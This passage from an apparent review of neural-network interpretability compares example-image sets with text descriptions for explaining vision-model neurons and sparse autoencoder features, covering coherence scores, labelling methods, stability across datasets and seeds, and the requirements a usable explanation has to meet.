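The new score predicts the drop better for CLIP, though neither score's correlation with the drop is significant when 16 or 32 features are removed. Filus and Pokuciński tried removing six different numbers of features, and the older score predicts the drop better at all six for DINOv3 and at four of the six for BLIP2.

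The success of both scores may also be partly due to the number of features that an autoencoder allows to be active at once (10, 32 or 64). If an image activates only 10 features, each of them probably carries more of the information about its class, so removing one does more damage. The new score also depends on this number directly. Two images that share only the feature in question have $T = 1/19 \approx 0.05$ with 10 active features each, but $1/127 \approx 0.01$ with 64. This difference matters because an autoencoder that Filus and Pokuciński examined in more detail had an average score of only 0.084. A comparison among autoencoders with the same number of active features would be more convincing.

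Doing without an encoder has other drawbacks. The score doesn't reflect how strongly a feature is active once it has passed the threshold, and it evaluates each feature using other features from the same autoencoder. If the autoencoder contains several near-copies of a feature that always activate together, they raise each other's scores. Filus and Pokuciński recommend checking for such cases by measuring how much the images' embeddings vary, but this requires the embeddings that the score was meant to avoid.

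The score is also lower for concepts that occur in varied surroundings. A feature that responds only to stripes might score low because the zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings it is active on share few other features. Filus and Pokuciński collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether their score matches people's judgments as well as the MonoSemanticity score does. For a set of example images, a corrected MonoSemanticity score from a single encoder currently seems the better choice.

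### Coherence and faithfulness

Even a perfect measure of coherence would not show whether an example set predicts the neuron's activations. For one of the highest-scoring neurons in Pach and colleagues' study, the top 16 images are all close-ups of koalas. Anyone who sees them will expect the neuron to respond to koalas, but the score does not show whether that expectation is correct.

Suppose, however, that a collection of 50,000 images contains 50 koalas and a neuron is active only on the 16 in close-up. The example images suggest that it responds to all 50, so the IoU between the suggested set and the active set is 16/50, or 0.32. Every coherence measure that compares the active images by their embeddings will still give a high score, because the calculation leaves out the other 34 koalas. A simulated forced-choice test would almost certainly miss them too, since they make up less than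 0.1% of the inactive images.

Now suppose a different neuron has an activation of 10 on the 50 koalas, 5 on 19,950 other animals, and 0 on everything else. Its top images are again all koalas. A concept vector that marks exactly the koalas has a correlation of only 0.10 with the activations, while one that marks all animals reaches 0.998. Clarity and the average over the top five images would be as high as for a pure koala detector. The MonoSemanticity score would be lower, because the other animals so outnumber the koalas that they dominate the weighted average.

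A faithful explanation doesn't need to be coherent either. Discarding all neurons with low clarity would remove the one that responds to apples and sports, although two small sets of images explain it fairly well.

A neuron with a single meaning can have example images that look incoherent. For example, a neuron that responds to triangles might have example images of toy windmills and dogs. A viewer who notices the triangles can predict the neuron's responses to new images, but the set gets a low similarity score if the encoder compares the images by subject.

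## Examples compared with words

For the neuron that responds to triangles, one word would be more useful than a set of images. A viewer may never notice the triangles in pictures of toy windmills and dogs, but the word "triangles" is enough to predict that the neuron will respond to a slice of pizza. The word helps only if it is right, however, and the methods that produce such descriptions mostly work from the same strongly activating images that the descriptions would replace.

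### From images to text

MILAN imitates people who describe sets of images. Its developers took the top images of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, marked the active regions, and asked people what the regions had in common. Three people described each set, according to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. A captioning model trained on their answers estimates $p(d \mid E_k)$, the probability that a person would give the description $d$ to the example set $E_k$. A second model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would give the same description to any neuron. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

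$$\log p(d \mid E_k) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The second term raises the score of descriptions that people rarely give. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.10 for this set and 0.10 for any neuron, while "splashes of water" has 0.08 for this set and 0.0001 for any neuron. Ordinary captioning would choose "an object", but MILAN chooses "splashes of water" because it scores −0.68 and "an object" scores −1.84.

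*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes each neuron with a word from a fixed list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP embeds every word and every image in the probing dataset. The dot products of a word's embedding with all the image embeddings form that word's concept vector, and the method picks the word whose vector best fits the neuron's activations on those images.

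In principle, Oikarinen and Weng's method uses a neuron's whole activation vector, but in practice it uses only the neuron's top 100 images. When they compared the full vectors by cosine similarity, they found the right class name for only 16% of the neurons in a ResNet-50's final layer. A formula that uses only the top 100 images found it for 95%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. This formula roughly multiplies CLIP's probabilities for a word across the 100 images, so the word has to fit nearly all of them. For a neuron that responds to both apples and sports, a vague word that fits every image moderately well could beat "apple", which fits only half.

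Schmalwasser and colleagues apply the same formula to the 100 images that best match a concept direction. They prefer words to a gallery of images because a person has to interpret the gallery before telling anyone else what the concept is.

All three methods sometimes produce texts that a person looking at the images would reject:

| Method | What the images seem to share | Text |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Sea life | "similar color patterns" |
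| MILAN | A crowd of people | "athletes" |
| CLIP-Dissect | Stripes | "zebra" |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | The color white | "inbox" |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | The handwritten digit 1 | "makefile" |

MILAN also described a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. Some of these errors probably come from CLIP's training, since few captions mention that a picture is mostly white. But people make similar mistakes. Both CLIP-Dissect and the human annotators labelled one early neuron "underwater" when it probably responds to blue.

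### A second approximation

A set of example images approximates the neuron, and a text written from it approximates the set. If the text depends on the neuron only through the images, it can't contain information about the neuron that the images lack. When the top images show only winter sports, a text based on them will leave out the dogs that activate the neuron less strongly. Oikarinen and Weng saw this when they drew random images from different parts of the activation range. Their descriptions fit images from the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only loosely related to the description. Descriptions of colors held up better than descriptions of objects.

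Converting images to text can lose more information. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a network on dark cats and light dogs, then described in words the direction that mattered most for the answer "cat". The top word for this same direction changed with the images they used. It was "nightlife" for full images, "ferries" for the best-matching crops from the whole dataset, and "darkness" for crops of the images that matched best overall.

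*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much is lost when words replace example images. The study covered 438 neurons in monkey V1, an early stage of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage. Each neuron had a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict the neuron's response to any image. The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses for each neuron. A language model captioned these images in detail, then condensed the captions into a short description.

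To compare the stages, Lad and colleagues measured how similar the two neurons in each pair are, first by the brain activity that their top images evoke and then by embeddings of the images or texts. The table shows how well the similarities at each stage correlate with those from brain activity.

| What represents each neuron | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its top images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions of these images | 0.36 | 0.51 |
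| The short description | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| New images made from the description | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The images score highest in both areas, and in V1 the short description scores much lower than the captions. The new images in the last row score higher than the description they were generated from. That description was the image generator's only information about the neuron, so it must contain more than its score suggests. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from the language embeddings, which seem to measure poorly whether two descriptions refer to things that look alike. The drop from the first row to the last, 0.09 in V4 and 0.28 in V1, is a fairer estimate of the loss from using text, although it also includes the generator's errors. These figures concern relations between neurons, so they don't show how well images or text predict a neuron's response to a new image.

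A text description can gain information that the example set lacks if researchers measure the neuron again. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests proposed descriptions against the neuron's activations, which can show that a description is wrong. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each description in a single pass and tested it only afterwards.

### Patterns that are hard to name

Images have the clearest advantage when no word fits what a neuron responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early labelling method that relies on a dataset of about 1,200 labelled concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method gives a neuron the label whose regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is active, measured by intersection over union (IoU). A neuron that responds to something not among the labels gets a poor score, however clear its example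 images are.

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches per neuron and said whether a phrase described most of them. The phrases came either from the method or from people who had looked at the top images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) later broke the results down by type of concept in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The percentages cover only neurons for which raters had already accepted a human-written phrase.

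| Layer | Neurons with an accepted phrase | Human phrases | Human phrases, textures | Automatic labels | Automatic labels, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 68% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 81% | 56% | 58% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 83% | 54% | 42% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 81% | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 96% | 71% | 39% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that textures are especially hard for people to label. The figures support this only for the first layer, which had just 19 texture neurons. In the other layers, human phrases for textures did about as well as those for other concepts overall. The first column is better evidence for using images, since about four in ten neurons in the first layer had no phrase that raters accepted. But the images for some of these neurons may have been just as puzzling.

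The automatic labels do worst in the first layer, which Bau and colleagues attribute to the limited range of colors and textures in their dataset. A larger vocabulary seems to help. When crowdworkers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for a ResNet-50 from 1 to 5, the first layer averaged 3.90 and the other layers between 3.38 and 3.50. Random words averaged 2.61 across the layers and networks tested, so the raters were generous. The networks and rating tasks differ between the two studies, but low-level patterns evidently aren't always hard to describe if the vocabulary includes the right word, such as "green" for a neuron that responds to green.

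A more persistent problem is that several descriptions can fit the same images. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk", while people wrote "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", while people wrote "windows". In each case, both descriptions may fit the top images, but they lead to different predictions about whether the neuron would respond to a photograph of window blinds or a chessboard. Keeping the images avoids settling on one description too early, but it also leaves each viewer to choose one privately.

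### What words add

A text description has to specify how broad a category activates the neuron, while example images can leave this unclear. From nine photographs of flamingos, a viewer can't tell whether a heron would also activate the neuron. Whoever writes the description has to guess between "flamingo", which excludes herons, and "bird", which includes them, but other people can then test that guess on photographs of herons. Words can also express relations and exceptions that a viewer might miss, such as "grass near animals" or "Border Collies without Leonbergers".

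A text label can name something that the example images don't show. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier using a probing dataset without any birds or dogs. CLIP-Dissect still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons and the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. It correctly labeled the little blue heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A person given those pictures as the explanation would almost certainly have wrongly predicted what activates the neuron.

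This result is consistent with the point that a text can't contain more information about the neuron than the images do. The pictures must have had something in common with herons, perhaps color and shape, that CLIP detected and a person would have overlooked. An image-based rule that uses CLIP might also rank herons highly, although nobody has tested this. The word's advantage is that it puts what CLIP detected into a form people understand. Most of the species and breeds were still wrong, and final-layer neurons are unusually easy to describe because each one stands for a named class.

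Text descriptions also make neurons easy to search and count. MILAN's developers used them to examine networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. They searched the descriptions of thousands of neurons for words such as "face" and "nose", and found 142 face neurons in these networks, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Blurring had therefore not stopped the networks from learning to detect faces. The images for these neurons showed that several seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces, a distinction the word "face" does not capture.

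In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. They then tested it on photographs with random, usually wrong, names. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". Removing 13 of these raised accuracy, initially 58.8%, by 4.9 percentage points, whereas removing neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to remove; when they decided without them, the gain was 3.1 points. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to be useful, even if many were imprecise.

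Searching for neurons doesn't strictly require a text description of each one, since SemanticLens compares a search phrase directly with the averaged embeddings of each neuron's example images. It is harder to see how image embeddings could replace text for some other uses. For example, MILAN's developers counted the adjectives in each neuron's description and found that removing the neurons whose descriptions had the most adjectives damaged an image classifier more than removing random neurons.

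### Testing a description with new images

Researchers can also test a description on images generated from it, as in *CoSy*. For their monkey neurons, Lad and colleagues generated several images from each description, then rotated, resized and shifted them slightly to get the strongest predicted response. For neurons with enough baseline activity, they also wrote a description of the 15 least activating images and used it to look for the weakest response. The table shows the share of neurons for which the best image landed among the most extreme 5% or 1% of responses to natural photographs. The baseline uses random photographs, adjusted in the same way.

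| Neurons and goal | Extreme 5% | Extreme 5%, baseline | Extreme 1% | Extreme 1%, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activate | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppress | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Short descriptions clearly capture something that matters to most of these neurons, but the baseline may exaggerate how much. Even without any adjustment, the best of ten random photographs would land in the top 5% for about 40% of neurons, so the baseline apparently allowed fewer tries with random photographs than with generated images. For the top 1%, the figure would be about 10%, still far below the 80% or more that the descriptions achieved. A stricter baseline would use images generated from another neuron's description, to test whether the description has to match the neuron.

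Like *CoSy*'s scores, the test is lenient towards incomplete descriptions. A description that is too broad can also pass, because only the best image has to work. Lad and colleagues adjust each image to suit the neuron, so a description of a V1 neuron can get the orientation of an edge slightly wrong and still pass. The digital twins predict all the responses, so the results also depend on how well the twins predict responses to synthetic images.

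The low figure for suppression in V1 is this study's best evidence for explaining neurons with images instead of text. Lad and colleagues found that the least activating images formed coherent sets, but the descriptions written from these sets often failed to produce images that suppressed the neuron. Either the language model failed to describe the pattern or the image generator failed to draw it, and someone looking at the 15 images would not depend on either model.

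### Comparing the two directly

Chiaburu and colleagues come close to comparing pictures with text. In their automatic test, the language model explains a sparse autoencoder feature using patch captions of five images that strongly activate the feature. It then predicts the feature's activations on five other such images and five random ones, again from captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

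For two of the features, 16 people did a similar task with the pictures themselves. They scored an average of 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. The language model, working from captions, scored 0.66 and 0.88. Captions therefore preserved enough information for these two features, but both respond to things with common names, for which text should work best. The comparison also changes both who makes the prediction and what they see, so the language model may have scored higher only because it was more consistent than the participants.

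Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one of their tests, the score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions do carry information. They acknowledge that captions discard visual detail and that many of the resulting explanations are generic. A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the captions left it out, or that the language model failed to work it out. They note that newer models could do the task from the images directly, which would remove the captions as a possible cause of low scores.

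The text scores also disagree with scores based on image similarity. The autoencoder with the highest text score, 0.43, had the second-lowest MonoSemanticity score, 0.001. This may be weak evidence about how words compare with images, because that autoencoder's features are active on fewer than 1% of patches. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula from the preprint by Pach and colleagues, rare features would have MonoSemanticity scores close to 0 whatever their images showed. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people both located and described features, and they tended to give better descriptions for the networks whose features they located more accurately.

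Neither Lad and colleagues nor Chiaburu and colleagues compared three groups of people who saw a text, example images or both for the same neuron. The forced-choice studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and Colin compared different kinds of images and different kinds of neurons, but had no group that saw only a text. A three-group experiment would need little new equipment. All participants could choose between the same pairs of new images, and the researchers could write the texts from the examples the other groups see. The pairs would have to include near misses, such as a flamingo and a heron.

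## What a usable non-text representation needs

Comparing example images with text is only fair if the images explain the neuron well. A high score isn't enough, because some candidate representations score perfectly and explain nothing. There are five requirements, each of which rules out a candidate that would otherwise look acceptable.

### A value for every input

Oikarinen and colleagues require in Appendix B.2 that a non-text explanation come with a way of generating a concept vector. Without one, nine photographs of flamingos offered as the explanation of a neuron give no prediction for a tenth photograph, so nobody can show that the explanation is wrong.

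Yan and colleagues ask for slightly more. They define a concept as a function that takes any image and gives the probability that the concept is present. A fixed list of values for 10,000 probing images doesn't meet this definition, because it has no value for any other image.

A rule that gives 1 to the nine photographs on the wall and 0 to everything else meets the requirement, but a test on new images would show that it is useless.

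### A value that does not come from the neuron

Testing on new images doesn't expose the phrase "whatever activates neuron 214". The argument has six steps:

1. Any procedure that gives every input a number produces a concept vector.
2. Running the network on the input and reading off the activation of neuron 214 is such a procedure.
3. Its concept vector equals the neuron's activation vector on every dataset, including images that nobody used to write the explanation.
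4. Correlation, AUPRC and IoU all reach their maximum of 1 when the two vectors are equal (for IoU, both vectors need the same cutoff).
5. The phrase therefore gets a perfect score in every test.
6. Someone who knows only this phrase can't say whether the neuron responds to flamingos, trucks or anything else.

So a perfect score doesn't guarantee an explanation. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 are hard to dispute, so step 1 is the one to restrict. The problem with the phrase is that nobody can apply it without the network. Requiring an explanation to be a "human-interpretable approximation", as Oikarinen and colleagues put it, doesn't exclude the phrase, because it is in plain English.

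It must be possible to work out the value for a new image without running the network being explained. Appendix B.2 doesn't include this requirement, but it follows from the argument. Human judges and outside encoders meet it. Activations recorded earlier on the probing dataset are allowed, since nobody could choose the examples without them.

### Rules built on the neuron's own layer

Some similarity rules come close to reading the neuron's activation directly. Foote notes that summing the products in his neuron embedding and applying the activation function would give the neuron's activation. A rule that compares these embeddings must therefore first almost run the neuron on the new image.

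Such a rule can still be wrong. If the examples have the contributions $(8,1,0,0)$ and a new photograph has $(0.8,0.1,0,0)$, the cosine similarity is 1, even though the new contributions sum to 0.9 instead of 9. The rule doesn't simply copy the neuron, but it fails the test in which the network is switched off.

Leaving out the weights and comparing only the activations that feed into the neuron seems safer. However, averaging the examples partly recovers the weights. To see this, suppose the neuron receives $d = 2048$ inputs that are independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its weights are random too, scaled to a length of 1. There is nothing here to understand. A researcher averages the inputs of the top $m$ out of 50,000 cases and rates new cases by their dot product with this average. Because the top cases are the ones that match the weights best, their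 average leans towards the weights. If $s$ is the neuron's average activation on the top cases, the correlation between the ratings and the neuron's activations on new cases is about

$$\rho \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + (d-1)/m}}.$$

With 30 examples, $s$ is about 3.5 and the correlation is 0.39. With 1,000 examples, $s$ is about 2.4 and the correlation is 0.86. An unrelated encoder would score about 0. Real activations aren't independent noise, so these figures won't carry over exactly. Still, a rule built on the neuron's own inputs can score fairly well without capturing any meaning. The same problem arises when CLIP's embeddings are used to explain a sparse autoencoder trained on those embeddings.

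Filus and Pokuciński measure coherence with a similarity score computed from an autoencoder's active features. If that score were used to predict whether one of those features is active on a new image, there would be a smaller leak, because the score already counts the feature being predicted. When it is the only feature the new image shares with an example, their similarity is slightly above 0 instead of exactly 0. Leaving the tested feature out of the count would fix this, unless the autoencoder contains near-copies of it.

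Foote uses internal representations with good reason, since an outside encoder may impose distinctions the model doesn't make. For toy windmills and dogs' ears, the network's own activations may reveal a shared triangle that CLIP overlooks. This is a strong argument for using them to choose and group the examples. Once the examples are grouped, a person or an outside encoder can produce the values for new images, so that step doesn't rely circularly on the network's own activations.

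### An explanation that a person can take in

Suppose the explanation is a table of 10,000 photographs with the neuron's activation printed next to each. To predict the activation for a new photograph, a program uses a separate encoder to find the closest photograph in the table and copies its activation. This method gives a value for every input without running the network, and it predicts well if the table covers enough kinds of image.

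But the table doesn't help a reader understand the neuron. It is the activation vector with pictures added, and the explanation was supposed to make that vector understandable. Reading the table once, at five seconds per photograph, would take almost 14 hours, and the table for the next neuron would contain the same photographs with different numbers.

The word "human-interpretable" in Oikarinen and colleagues' definition covers this case, though they don't say how many images are too many. People could evidently use the eighteen images in the forced-choice studies, but those studies don't establish the limit.

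People need to understand the similarity rule as well as the images. Suppose nine photographs of flamingos, combined with CLIP, predict a neuron's activations with a correlation of 0.8. The viewer sees the photographs but not the embeddings. If CLIP's embeddings place them near other wading birds, but the viewer thinks they are about the color pink, the 0.8 doesn't measure how well the viewer's explanation predicts the neuron. Researchers can check for this mismatch by asking people to rate how similar new images are to the photographs and comparing their ratings with CLIP's scores for the same images.

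### A boundary

The photographs in any set share many properties, so pointing at them doesn't settle which property is meant. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or "white". The linguist can rule out the last two by asking about other animals and other white things. Quine argued that "undetached rabbit part" is harder to rule out, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

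Quine's hard case, whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", doesn't matter for neurons. Every photograph that shows a rabbit also shows undetached rabbit parts, so both readings give the same concept vector. Easier ambiguities, which further questions could settle, cause more trouble because a viewer with nine photographs can't ask any.

Suppose two neurons each respond to a weighted sum of how much an image looks like a bird and how pink it is. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for neuron A, and 0.1 and 0.9 for neuron B.

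| Image | Bird | Pink | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heron | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pink flower | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both neurons activate most on flamingos and least on trucks, so an explanation made from the extremes would be the same for both, even though they respond completely differently to herons.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) proves that seeing the inputs that activate a neuron most and least, along with both activations, can't guarantee more accurate predictions of its other activations than always guessing the midpoint. For any prediction method and every neuron, there is another neuron with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong, on some input, by at least half of the activation range. Knowing that the neuron belongs to a trained neural network doesn't improve this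 guarantee.

The next table gives some of their results for the easiest of the three tasks they consider, telling whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It shows whether the extremes are always enough to do this.

| What the user knows about the function | Enough? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is part of a trained neural network | No |
| It never decreases as its inputs increase | No |
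| It is linear in several inputs, like neurons A and B | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in a single input | Yes |

These are worst-case results. The input that the user gets wrong may be a strange pattern that nobody would photograph, and real example sets contain more than two images. People did well with photographs in the forced-choice studies, so extremes are often informative in practice. But the theorem means that any success depends on assumptions that the images don't supply. A similarity rule, for example, assumes that the activation differs little between similar images.

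It helps to add near misses, images that resemble the examples but activate the neuron only weakly. If the neuron responds only to flamingos, a weakly activating image of a heron rules out "bird" and one of a pink flower rules out "pink", but one of a truck rules out neither. Most weakly activating images are, like the truck, too different from the examples to rule out such explanations. If 600 of 10,000 photographs show other birds, nine weakly activating photographs chosen at random have only about a 43% chance of including at least one of them.

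A researcher can find near misses automatically by taking the images that activate the neuron weakly and keeping those most similar to the example set. This isn't circular, because it uses the neuron's activations only on the probing images. If the examples show flamingos and the near miss is a heron, the neuron's weak response could be due to the heron's color, beak or posture. Pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a flamingo and the same flamingo recolored gray, would narrow this down.

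The need for a boundary is an inference from these cases, although Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test addresses the same concern that explanations can be too broad. The forced-choice studies didn't look for near misses, so they don't show how much near misses would help people.

### Stability across datasets

An explanation should describe the neuron rather than the images that happened to be available. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the top examples for a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, suggested different concepts in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people pulling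 out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Each set of ten sentences looked convincing by itself, but the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. For random directions in the layer's activation space, they found patterns in 82% of top sets, about the same as for neurons, so a coherent set is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

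Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Oikarinen and colleagues also attribute the illusion to the study's looking only at strongly activating inputs. They have a point, since an explanation like "questions about songs" would score badly on a mixture of all four datasets. The study used an old language model, but the reasoning applies to any network whose example images come from a single collection.

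Yan and colleagues name faithfulness and stability across probing datasets as the two central challenges in explaining neurons. To measure stability, they resample the original dataset 100 times with replacement, label the neuron on each resampled dataset, and count how often the most frequent label appears. They tested CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, which both describe neurons in words.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
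|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

Even small changes to the dataset therefore often change the label. Some of these label changes may be harmless, because a switch between near-synonyms counts as a different label. But all the new datasets come from the same collection, so the test can't reveal a pattern like the one that BERT's neuron showed only in novels. A high score also doesn't prove that a label is right, because a method that always answered "object" would score 100%.

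Yan and colleagues also use the 100 runs to build a set of likely labels for each neuron. With CLIP-Dissect, the set needs about three labels to cover at least 90% of the runs for the ResNet-50, and about six for the other two networks. Their guarantee that the set contains the right label holds only if that label is among the candidates and fits clearly better than the rest.

Example sets need a slightly different test. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original images, so more than a third of a neuron's top 15 will typically be missing. If other flamingos take their place, the explanation hasn't changed in any way that matters. It makes more sense to compare the concept vectors. If $c^{(1)}, \dots, c^{(K)}$ are the vectors that $K$ resampled example sets produce on one fixed collection of new images, their average correlation

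$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \rho\big(c^{(i)}, c^{(j)}\big)$$

is close to 1 for a stable explanation. The extra work is modest because the embeddings can be reused. For CLIP-Dissect with about 1,200 candidate labels, Yan and colleagues found that 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time.

### Stability across encoders and random seeds

The same formula can compare concept vectors from different encoders, because correlation ignores differences in the general level of similarity, such as the one Filus and Pokuciński found between CLIP and DINOv3. But a similarity cutoff must be set again for each encoder, since a value of 0.5 might accept about half of all photographs with CLIP and hardly any with DINOv3.

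Random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine how training starts, matter most for sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than as the list of features the model really uses.

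The share of features that are stable depends heavily on how many the autoencoder allows to be active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUC of 0.869, so researchers may not need to train several autoencoders to identify them.

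Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They aren't pure noise, however, because two autoencoders may find the same plane in activation space but divide it differently. For instance, one run may use directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the other $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$. The features from the two runs then have different top examples.

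This kind of instability belongs to the feature rather than its explanation. An example set can describe a feature perfectly even if no other training run would produce that feature, but presenting the set as a discovery about the underlying model would still be misleading. Applying the stability requirement to example sets is an inference, and so is extending it from datasets to encoders, because the evidence on datasets comes from words and sentences and the evidence on seeds comes from language models.

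### When feature visualizations can be trusted

Synthetic images may not excite a neuron in the same way as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1's output neurons, whose classes are known. For a class such as "cat", they compared the activations that the visualization produces throughout the network with those that real cat photographs produce. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

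In the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0, so they resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Low similarity in the earliest layers would be unsurprising, since a synthetic image needn't have natural colors or textures. But the middle layers supposedly detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the detectors for cat parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

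The images are still informative, since people who saw only visualizations in the forced-choice studies did considerably better than chance. The results fit Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualizations for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them, and to show real examples alongside. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behavior on ordinary photographs.

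### Requirements that conflict

The need for few images conflicts with the need for a clear boundary. In the example with two properties, one image of a heron was enough to distinguish neurons A and B. With twenty properties, a viewer might need nineteen well-chosen contrast images, which is more than the nine people usually see. A text explanation such as "flamingos but not other pink birds" excludes a whole class of images at once.

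Larger sets are also more stable. Dreyer and colleagues needed about 30 images before a neuron's average embedding stabilized. A researcher could let the program use all 30 and show the viewer nine of them, but then the program and the viewer would have different explanations, and someone would have to check that the two explanations agree.

An encoder that is independent of the neuron may fail to capture the pattern that the neuron detects. The network's own activations are the most sensitive similarity measure available, but they can't be used for prediction. Including near misses can also make a set less stable, because the near misses depend on which images are in the collection. A heron, for example, can appear among them only if the collection contains herons.

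### Three rules compared

The table applies the requirements to three similarity rules. It assumes that the average and the classifier use an outside encoder.

| Requirement | Human judges | Average embedding | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for every input | Affordable only for a sample | Yes | Yes |
| Independent of the neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new images |
| A person can take it in | Yes | The images, but not the rule | The images, but not the weights |
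| Clear boundary | Only with near misses | Only with an added cutoff | Yes, if trained on near misses |
| Stable | Varies with the judges | Good with about 30 images, but varies with the encoder | Varies with the encoder and the counterexamples |

Human judges work best, but they are expensive. Their disagreements are also useful. If half of them accept an image and half reject it, the examples don't make clear whether the neuron responds to images like it, and the researcher can add that image to the set along with the neuron's activation on it.

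The average embedding is the rule that takes the least computation, but it doesn't come with a cutoff. The cutoff can be set halfway between the lowest-scoring example and the highest-scoring near miss. If a near miss scores higher than some of the examples, no cutoff will separate them, probably because the set has several meanings or the encoder doesn't capture what the neuron responds to.

The trained classifier draws the best boundary, but it can gradually turn into the lookup table. It predicts better as it learns from more of the neuron's recorded activations, while the viewer still sees the same nine photographs. To give the classifier and the viewer the same explanation, the researcher would have to train it only on the images shown. The classifier would overfit to so few images, so it is safer to score each new image by its similarity to the examples minus its similarity to the near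 misses.
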